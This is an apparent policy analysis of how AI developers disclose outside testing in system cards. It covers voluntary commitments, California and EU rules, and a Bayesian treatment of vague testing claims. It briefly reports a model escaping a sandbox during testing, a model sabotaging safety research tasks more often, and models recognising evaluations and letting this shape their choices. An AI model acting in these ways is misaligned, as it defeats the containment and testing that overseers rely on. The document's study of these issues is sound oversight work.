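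The headings for external testing in the Mythos 5.1 card are "External testing", "Additional external testing", "External red teaming" and "Incident reported during external testing". The sections cover AI research, cyber safeguards, prompt injection and alignment. None of the headings includes an organisation's name, so a reader has to open each section to find out who did the work.

The five claims name two organisations, each of which ran a defined evaluation: METR on AI research and Gray Swan on prompt injection. OpenAI's claim about jailbreak testing names nobody, and its survey reply on GPT-5.5 also refers to unnamed "external redteamers". Jailbreak testing often involves individual contractors, some of whom may not want their names published. Without naming them, a developer could still disclose how many people took part, how long they spent or how many jailbreaks they found.

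OpenAI also doesn't report the external testers' results separately. It writes that it knows from offline tests and from its programme of internal and external jailbreak testing that Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't tell from this whether the external testers found the same improvement as OpenAI's staff or a much smaller one.

Anthropic's unnamed partner presents the opposite problem. The summary reports a specific and unwelcome finding, that the model escaped the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity and says it is reporting it "for transparency". But the summary gives only Anthropic's rating, and readers can't ask the partner whether it agrees without knowing its name. METR is named alongside a reassuring finding, while the partner in an embarrassing one is anonymous, but this may be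 a coincidence because there is only one example of each. Anthropic does give the incident its own section on page 96.

Anthropic's June card included UK AISI's results on Mythos 5, but eWeek reported that UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. eWeek also reported that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations after a failure to which both its security controls and the model's behaviour contributed, but did not establish that this was why UK AISI lacked access. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an outside commentary (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports that the November card covers UK AISI testing again, in section 6.5.7. An evaluator's name in one card is therefore weak evidence that it tested the next model.

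Outsiders also contribute to work that should not count as third-party testing. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished results for it but did not assess the model, and OpenAI calls it an internal evaluation. By contrast, another evaluation in the same card carries the name of an outside organisation, Sequitur Research. In a simulated laboratory, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its initial findings.

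The biology trials in Anthropic's November card are harder to classify. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The quoted passages do not identify the graders or their employer. The participants used the model, so they were closer to experimental subjects than to evaluators. If the graders came from outside Anthropic, their scores would be an outside judgement within a trial that Anthropic reports.

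### Evaluators' own reports can go beyond the card

METR's text on Mythos 5.2 is the only passage in the table that states every item. METR (2026) based its conclusions, as of 23 September, on API access and some information from Anthropic. It considered the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, largely because of the model's performance on NanoGPT Speedrun and Anthropic's answers in a questionnaire and interview. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

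By the time the card appeared on 9 November, METR had finished a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, using much more internal information. In the card, METR directed readers to that assessment and explained that the snapshot it had tested appears there as "Model 3 Early". According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in the assessment that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

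Mowshowitz finds that estimate hard to reconcile with Anthropic's decision that the model had not triggered Autonomy Threat Model 2, a risk category in the company's safety framework. He agrees with Anthropic firmly on the biological threshold and tentatively that misalignment risk is low. The dispute over autonomy is about how to apply a threshold, which METR's findings alone don't settle. But someone who read only the September observations would have missed the evidence central to that dispute.

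Evaluators of GPT-6.2 Astra published their own reports about two weeks after the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) appeared on 2 December. SecureBio tested several variants of the same checkpoint with different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. It gained access on 26 October, sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

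SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological capability. Its most consequential finding was that an early variant without the separate filters that normally screen for biological misuse rarely refused in a test involving requests to evade screening. Earlier models had refused in the same condition. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

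SecureBio's three-paragraph account covers at least six of the seven disclosure items. It also reports a fault and its correction, which a statement about the final model could omit without being false. The account shows that the model briefly lost one layer of protection and that an outsider noticed. It does not show that public users were ever exposed to the fault, since the faulty variant lacked the production filters.

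UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out a day earlier. It describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no attack route deliberately built in. Both Astra models solved it, and UK AISI calls it the hardest such network it has built. UK AISI says in the abstract that it had disabled the cyber safeguards and that the results do not reflect performance in public use. A developer would overstate what an ordinary user could do with the model if it quoted the result without saying the safeguards were off, and would understate what the underlying model can do if it quoted only a test with safeguards on.

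Evaluators' websites can supply facts missing from a system card, but may do so late. UK AISI published its Zero Energy results almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's card came out. If a developer doesn't name the evaluator, readers also don't know whose website to check.

### What has changed since 2025

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI names the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among the evaluators it had worked with, and refers readers to the o3 system card for some of their findings. It also says that outside assessors received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. That is more specific about what was tested than the Astra card's jailbreak claim, though this compares a survey reply with a summary.

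OpenAI's 2026 cards still name outside testers, including UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and Sequitur Research. A longer list doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI discloses more overall, since it could reflect more testing, a wider range of risks or simply more willingness to give credit.

Anthropic had already named testers in 2025, and the clearest change for Anthropic came within 2026. METR's June page on Mythos 5 opens with a list of the evidence METR used. From September, METR's pages open with a note on independence, which says that the agreement was unpaid and that Anthropic could edit the text. METR published the note, so it deserves at least part of the credit for the improvement. Anthropic's summary sentence about METR hardly changed.

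There is less evidence on the other developers, and most of it comes from the surveys described earlier. In those surveys, Google DeepMind and Meta named testers in 2026 but not in 2025. Survey replies can't show whether the companies now disclose more in their system cards. There is no comparable evidence on Moonshot.

### How outside readers judge the cards

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula produced the most systematic outside assessment, which covers Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Simula reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing systems, proprietary methods or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that the public API does not offer. When Simula published its findings, Anthropic had shut the models down worldwide in response to a US export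 control order, so outsiders could not use them at all and had to rely mostly on the card.

CAISS also criticised how Anthropic presented outside results. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, which Simula explains as working against attempts to test and evaluate its behaviour. The model was also worse than before at resisting prompt injection and handling the risk of self-harm. The card included these findings, but CAISS objected that Anthropic reported them quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

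The UK AISI finding would get full marks in the table for evaluator and result. The criticism is about the finding's prominence, which counting disclosure items does not measure. How serious the criticism is depends partly on the underlying rate, which Simula's article does not give. A sevenfold increase in a very rare behaviour could still leave it rare. Even so, a developer that summarises several outside findings can shape a reader's impression by choosing which to put first.

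CAISS also said that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes material from the tests later used to assess it. It said Anthropic had also, without explicitly telling users, added a background security measure that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks. An outside evaluator who did not know about such a measure might mistake a restricted model for a less capable one.

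Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about contamination and about how its models compared with competitors'. CAISS found similar limits on reproducibility in all three companies' cards and comparable safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. It treated both as industry-wide problems. Simula's article includes no response from any of the three companies.

Anthropic's November card reports that in 43% of the transcripts from its own automated audit, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. An outside evaluator's results would be open to the same doubt if the model recognised the evaluator's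 tests.

Even specialists do not read every part of these documents closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published four days after OpenAI's card, says the commentary skips material that looks as expected. Readers can therefore easily overlook a sentence about outside testing that barely changes between cards, like Anthropic's on METR, even when the work it describes has changed.

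## What have companies promised, and what does the law require them to say?

Between 2023 and 2026, the largest AI developers repeatedly promised to let outsiders test their models but rarely promised to say who they were, so a system card that doesn't name its outside testers usually breaks no promise. California law goes further and requires large developers to publish a summary of how far third-party evaluators were involved. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must tell a regulator much more than they have to publish.

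A promise is checkable, in the same sense as a claim, if someone outside the company could find out that it was broken. Whether they could depends on how the promise is worded and who holds the evidence.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration in July 2023. One was to conduct "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which the White House described as testing "carried out in part by independent experts". In their report on the announcement, O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments did not detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

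The words "in part" set no minimum. A company that hired one outside specialist for an afternoon could truthfully say that independent experts had done part of its testing. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show that the company's own staff had done all the testing, and only the company would have the records.

The July text also covered only models more powerful overall than every model already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It therefore did not require outside testing of a model slightly weaker than a competitor's best. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Now that California and the EU have such rules, a company could argue that parts of the commitments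 have lapsed.

The White House fact sheet issued with the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, raised the prospect of an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The order was issued, but the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The commitments remained in place, but nobody was responsible for monitoring them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to do that job from public documents in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including one for external red-teaming, and scored 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Apple, the sixteenth, signed that year. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest.

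The summary of the results lists every indicator that three or fewer of the 16 companies met and every one that 14 or more met. External red-teaming is on neither list, which implies that between four and 13 companies got credit for it. OpenAI was one of them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met a related indicator, for red-teaming, internal or external, that covered all the risk areas in the commitment.

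The scores rest entirely on what the companies disclosed. A company earned a point by publishing adequate documentation of outside red-teaming, without confirmation from the red-teamers. A company that did the testing but never wrote about it could score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the public reporting commitment obliged the companies to publish anything. Their indicators for that commitment include reporting on safety evaluations and on the adversarial testing used to decide whether a model was fit to release, but none concerns who did the work. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, listing what they did about each one.

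### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies, including xAI, Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate". The promise to consider external results is almost impossible to break, because a company that considered none could say that none were appropriate.

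Another clause comes closer to a promise of disclosure. The companies agreed to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing their models' risks, the adequacy of their safety frameworks and their adherence to those frameworks. The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by stating that no external actors take part. Saying nothing would break the promise, and people outside the company could detect that.

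The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside testing for Mistral's flagship model in 2026, and Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey. This is some evidence of a breach, but the Institute was looking for tests of one model, and a general explanation elsewhere might be enough to keep the promise. Z.ai replied to the survey that it had commissioned no outside testing, which probably satisfies the promise. A claim that names no one, such as "external experts help us to assess risk", would probably satisfy it too, since the signatories did not agree to identify anyone.

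The companies also allowed themselves to withhold details if disclosing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company makes that judgement, at least at first, and outsiders can't weigh the harm of disclosing something they haven't seen.

### What governance frameworks ask evaluators and developers to disclose

The Seoul wording is typical. *Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues, examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international declarations, technical guidance and the policies of six AI companies. It gave each framework one point for every kind of information that the framework said evaluation reports must or should disclose. For the company policies, it recorded whether the company disclosed the information. The table counts the points by type of framework.

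| Information | Regulations (6) | Other norms (9) | Company policies (6) | All (21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators are | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| What they evaluate | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| How they evaluate it | 1 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| Access and resources | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrity of the process | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |

Of the 21 frameworks, only the EU's rules and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a non-binding expert review, asked for disclosure of evaluators' access and resources. None of the six company policies disclosed access. Eight frameworks covered integrity, meaning how the evaluators were chosen and paid, three of them the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Of the six companies, only xAI scored no point for who the evaluators are. The Seoul commitments scored one point, for what companies should evaluate.

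The researchers found a similar pattern in evaluation reports, where access and integrity were also the weakest topics. Evaluators may leave these facts out because nobody asks for them, or the people who write frameworks may copy what reports already contain. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and they don't distinguish a framework that recommends a disclosure in passing from a law that requires it.

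The survey dates from early 2025, too early to include California's law, and several of the company policies have changed since. For the EU, it scored the AI Act together with a draft of the Code of Practice.

### Company safety frameworks

Company safety frameworks often leave open whether outside testing will happen, even though a framework should be easier to hold a company to than an international declaration, because the company writes it for its own models. The May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and adds that this may include independent third-party evaluators.

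OpenAI could release a model that no outsider had tested without contradicting either sentence. A passage on dangerous capabilities is a little firmer. OpenAI writes that when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it also considers evidence "such as" expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations. This describes how the company uses any outside evidence it has, but doesn't commit it to getting any.

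OpenAI makes firmer promises in the same document. It says it will review the framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. An outsider could catch a breach of the second promise by keeping an old copy and tracking the dates. If OpenAI removed the section on external experts, readers should learn of it, provided OpenAI considered the change material.

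*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of discretion across the industry. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and supported each of the 780 scores with a quotation and a reason. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, which the researchers say makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. The overall scores cover all of risk management, from setting thresholds to the role of the board, so they are a poor guide to promises about outside testing. The study also assesses only the frameworks, and a company may do more than its framework commits it to.

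Companies can reasonably defend "may". Good evaluators are scarce, a minor update may not need a fresh outside test, and METR turned down a direct evaluation of GPT-5.5 partly because it lacked capacity. A company that promised outside testing for every model could break that promise through no fault of its own. But it could avoid this by promising instead to publish, for each model, whether outsiders tested it and, if not, why. The EU's Code takes that approach, except that the explanation goes to the regulator.

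OpenAI has used similar qualifiers about disclosure. Under the Hiroshima reporting framework, AI companies describe how they follow a code of conduct agreed by the G7 countries. In an answer included in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". To show a breach, someone would have to know of a finding that OpenAI left out and show that reporting it had been both possible and relevant.

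OpenAI's advice to the field is stricter. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what assessments of the most advanced models increasingly need to disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, the elicitation methods, the resources available and the checks on the results. The list draws on OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*, published in May 2026. In the GPT-6 Astra card, the passage about external jailbreak testing leaves out most of the listed details. But the list is a recommendation about how to report evaluations, and OpenAI did not present it as a promise about every sentence in its system cards.

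### The undertakings of autumn 2026

Companies made more specific promises about outside evaluators in September 2026. Anthropic had pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

Ten days later OpenAI published its priorities and principles for third-party assessments. In *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, Constantin (2026) reports that the document lists four areas for outside work and seven principles for how it should run. OpenAI wants several assessors to examine its safety cases, each working on the parts that suit their expertise. A safety case is a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, including any risk that remains. The assessors would ask whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions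 in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception.

OpenAI also wants assessors with grey-box access to test whether its safeguards withstand jailbreaks and whether they stop the model from giving real help with cyber or biological attacks. The company writes that this access "should enable assessors to challenge our assumptions". This is one of the easier parts of the document to check, because an assessor who got only black-box access would know it and could tell the public, if free to do so.

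The principles give AI companies time to fix problems before assessors publish, and let the companies request redactions. In 2025 OpenAI had described a stricter arrangement, in which it reviewed and approved assessors' reports before publication. Requesting redactions gives a company less control than approving the report, if the assessor can refuse. A contract could make refusal difficult, so it matters whether the assessor can disclose that the company asked for cuts.

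OpenAI defines a "safety claim" in the document as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim must make clear which risks it applies to, under what conditions, what it assumes, and where it stops holding. The Astra card's claim about jailbreak testing does not meet that definition because the passage does not set out the conditions or limits. OpenAI published the card 19 days before the document, so it broke no promise, but readers can judge later cards by OpenAI's definition.

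On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed what *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls" (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord is voluntary, and President Trump told journalists that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

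The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the six companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. (Stan's list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI.) Fixed dates make promises easier to check, but the companies agreed to announce only one of the five commitments in the White House's timetable, a roadmap for technical safety controls. A company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract without announcing it, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work.

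Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the answer. The question is still fair, because the word "auditor" gives readers little assurance unless they know the firm and the standard it follows.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal in its first steps under these undertakings. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company. It also set out protocols for conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them.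 OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the organisation's six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and what it expects to publish.

So outsiders knew who the evaluators were before the work had produced any results. For two of the evaluators, they also knew how long the work would last and what it would cover. Most of the system card passages counted earlier gave less information than this, even though they described completed work.

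OpenAI still drew more criticism for this than for many vaguer statements. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what the company promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the pilot does not meet Altman's pledge of employee-level access. However, Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly satisfies the White House accord, as OpenAI says.

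The same programme may therefore keep one promise and break another, depending on how each is worded. Critics can compare "employee-level access" with the actual terms, while a general commitment to independent assessment can cover many arrangements. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague promises, since the more specific one exposed OpenAI to criticism even as it disclosed more. The pilot could also be a step towards full access, in which case it would be too early to call Altman's pledge broken, but the pledge is harder to judge because it has no date.

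### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. When such a company releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one, it must publish a transparency report. A system card can serve as the report.

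The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The Act does not require the company to use third-party evaluators, and it does not mention their names, their access, their methods or how much time they had.

"Extent" ordinarily means how much. On that reading, a card could leave out every evaluator's name and still comply if it gave some idea of the scale or scope of their work. The table applies this reading to four invented examples, but a court or the state's Attorney General might interpret the text differently.

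| What the card contains | Would it satisfy the requirement? |
|---|---|
| Nothing about third-party evaluators | Probably not, even if there were none, because the company has to summarise the extent of their involvement |
| "External experts tested the model" | Doubtful, because it shows that outsiders took part but not how much they did |
| "Two outside organisations spent three weeks testing biological and cyber risks" | Probably, although it names nobody |
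| "No third-party evaluator took part in these assessments" | Yes |

SB 53 may therefore do more to make companies say whether outside testing took place than to make them name the testers. Readers of a compliant card should be able to tell "not disclosed" from "not done", which they could not do with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro card in April 2025, but they would still not know whom to ask about the testing. The duty also covers only assessments of catastrophic risk under the company's own framework, so a card could omit outside work on other subjects, such as bias or privacy.

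A company may redact a published document to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator is not one of the listed grounds, though a company might argue that the relationship is a trade secret.

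These safeguards probably do little when a company never names the tester. If the Act doesn't require the name, a company that left it out when writing the document has redacted nothing and doesn't have to explain the omission. A company that redacted a tester's name would have to tell readers more than one that wrote only "external experts".

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed that outsiders had tested its safeguards against biological weapons would risk violating this rule. A company that let readers believe a short methodology review was a full test might also risk violating it, although it would be harder to prove that the company's statement was misleading. The evidence would be in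 contracts and access logs, which the Attorney General, unlike ordinary readers, could try to obtain through legal proceedings.

Breaches can cost a company up to $1 million each, including breaches of its own safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a breach of a framework. The Act requires companies to describe their approach to using third parties. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote partly to comply with the Act, says that the company "may" seek their input. If OpenAI used no outside evaluators for a model, it is hard to see which sentence of the framework it would have violated. The Act therefore gives companies another reason to write "may", because a company that had promised two independent evaluations of every model would face a penalty for skipping one.

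### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers the most capable models. These companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is optional. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter goes further than SB 53 because it requires outside testing as well as a statement about it. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must have suitably qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk. A signatory can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.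 Appendix 3.4 covers what evaluators need, including expertise, access to the model, computing power and enough time, with at least 20 business days as a guideline.

Signatories report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. They have to describe the access and resources they gave to outside evaluators and explain why they chose those evaluators. They must also supply any available reports from the evaluators, subject to confidentiality, and let them keep control over publishing their findings. A company that used no outside evaluator has to justify this under one of the two exceptions.

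The AI Office should therefore receive most of the disclosure items, including access, which was missing from all five of the September 2026 claims. The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to name an evaluator or mention that one took part.

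A company could thus comply fully with the Code while publishing only an unattributed claim. The missing details would still exist, and an official could check them. This makes a claim about a signatory's model somewhat more credible, because the company would be taking a risk if it told the public one thing and the AI Office another. But readers can't see whether the AI Office has checked anything, and they can't assume that an outside test took place, because the company may have used an exception.

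OpenAI's framework also serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. It makes outside evaluation sound optional, although Appendix 3.5 of the Code makes it the default for signatories. Someone who read only this document would underestimate what OpenAI must do in Europe.

### New York, federal testing and enforcement

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The state then agreed to amendments that brought the act close to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and has not yet affected any system card.

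The US federal government has its own voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that officials had no plans to publish it and that only a select group of companies would know the details. A developer could truthfully write that the government had tested its model under this framework, and readers would know who ran the tests but could not look up what they involved or what counted as passing.

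A limited search found no case of a regulator penalising a company for what it disclosed, or failed to disclose, about outside evaluators. This is weak evidence that companies are complying, because the rules are so new. California's Act has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Its fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

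## How much should a vague testing claim change a reader's mind?

Neither the companies' promises nor the laws now in force guarantee that the public will learn who tested a model or how, so readers have to decide what to make of claims that omit most of the disclosure items. One way is to compare how likely the company would be to make the claim if the model were dangerous with how likely it would be if the model were not. The claim should change a reader's mind only to the extent that those likelihoods differ.

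Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns this comparison into a number. It starts with a prior, the probability a reader assigns to something before seeing the evidence, and yields a posterior, the probability the reader should assign to it afterwards.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a certain dangerous capability. An outside evaluator tests for it and finds nothing. Suppose also that the test never flags a model that lacks the capability.

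Imagine 1,000 such models, 200 of which have the capability. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models will miss 40 of them and clear all 800 of the others. It will therefore find nothing in 840 models, of which 40, or 4.8%, are dangerous. A weaker test that catches only 20% will miss 160 dangerous models. It will find nothing in 960 models, of which 16.7% are dangerous.

The general formula uses *p* for the prior and *s* for the test's sensitivity, the share of dangerous models that it catches:

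P(dangerous, given that the test found nothing) = *p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)]

The numerator is the probability that the model is dangerous and the test missed the danger. The denominator adds to this the probability that the model is not dangerous, in which case the test was certain to find nothing.

When a developer writes "external experts found no dangerous capability", the reader doesn't know which test the experts used. If the reader thinks the two tests are equally likely, the chance of missing a dangerous model is 50%, the average of 20% and 80%, and the formula gives 11.1%. This is slightly more than 10.7%, the midpoint of the two earlier answers, because a result of "nothing found" is more common with the weak test and so makes it a little more likely that the experts used that test.

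| What the reader learns | Likelihood if the model is dangerous | Likelihood if it is not | Calculation | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test that catches 80% of cases found nothing | 20% | 100% | 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.80) | 4.8% |
| A test that catches 20% of cases found nothing | 80% | 100% | 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.80) | 16.7% |
| One of these two tests, equally likely, found nothing | 50% | 100% | 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80) | 11.1% |
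| The company says "tested by external experts", as it would whatever the result | 100% | 100% | 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80) | 20% |

In the last row, the company doesn't give a result. If it would have published the same words after a bad result, those words are equally likely whether the result was good or bad, so the reader should stay at 20%. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls such a signal "neutral" because it leaves every prior unchanged.

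A reader rarely knows what a company would have done after a bad result. Suppose there is an even chance that it would have kept quiet about the testing, and that the reader still can't tell which test the experts used. If the model is dangerous, the company then makes the claim 75% of the time. In 50% of cases the test misses the danger, and in another 25% the test finds it but the company makes the claim anyway. The probability that the model is dangerous, given the claim, is 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or 15.8%. The claim should lower the reader's estimate of the danger, but less than half as much as a statement that the experts found nothing.

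The example also assumes that companies commission outside tests equally often for dangerous and harmless models. If they test the models that worry them more often, the fact that a model was tested is, on its own, slight evidence that it is dangerous. The EU's Code of Practice skews testing this way to some extent, because it lets signatories skip an outside test for a model at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

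### Picking the best of several tests

A company that commissions several tests can publish the one that looks best. Suppose each test catches 80% of dangerous models, the tests miss independently, and the company publishes a single report that found nothing. If it commissioned only that test, the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 4.8%, as before. If it commissioned five, at least one would miss a dangerous model 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and the estimate falls only to 14.4%. With ten tests, the estimate falls only to 18.2%, so the published report is accurate but has almost no value as evidence.

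If all five tests had found nothing, the estimate would have dropped below 0.01%. That figure depends heavily on the tests being independent, which is doubtful for AI evaluations. If five evaluators all fail to draw out a model's full ability for the same reason, their results provide little more evidence than one evaluator's.

Milgrom modelled selective reporting with a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and a buyer who can take in only a few of them. The salesman can choose what to show but can't lie. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by acting differently, he always shows the most favourable pieces. The buyer therefore assumes that everything the salesman left out is no better than the worst piece he showed.

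People only partly allow for others choosing which evidence to show them. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a sender saw a hidden value and clues to it, and could show some of the clues to a receiver, who then guessed the value. Senders wanted high guesses and receivers wanted accurate ones. Each sender could show up to one clue or up to three. The pool of clues was either no larger than that limit or contained 10 or 50.

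Senders often hid unfavourable clues when they had none to spare, but when they had many, they hid almost nothing and showed the best ones. Receivers grew more sceptical as the pool grew, but on average they guessed too high in all six versions of the experiment. Their errors were about as large for hidden clues as for hand-picked ones, but hand-picking did more damage overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders refused to show flattering clues when the true value was low, so the messages were more informative than the theory predicted.

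Those receivers knew how many clues the sender had, but readers of a system card usually don't know how many tests a company commissioned, or on how many checkpoints. The theoretical paper *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) studies this harder case, in which a sender can run additional experiments and the receiver sees one only if the sender discloses its outcome. Farina and colleagues also find that rules requiring senders to disclose a fixed number of clues do little when the pool is large. By the same reasoning, a developer required to publish one outside result could still choose a flattering one.

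### The argument that silence signals the worst

So far the reader has treated an undescribed test as equally likely to be strong or weak. This is too generous, according to a well-known argument in economics called unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of apples. Buyers can see that a box has room for 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted the apples inside. The seller may say nothing but may not lie. If he says "at least six", buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty.

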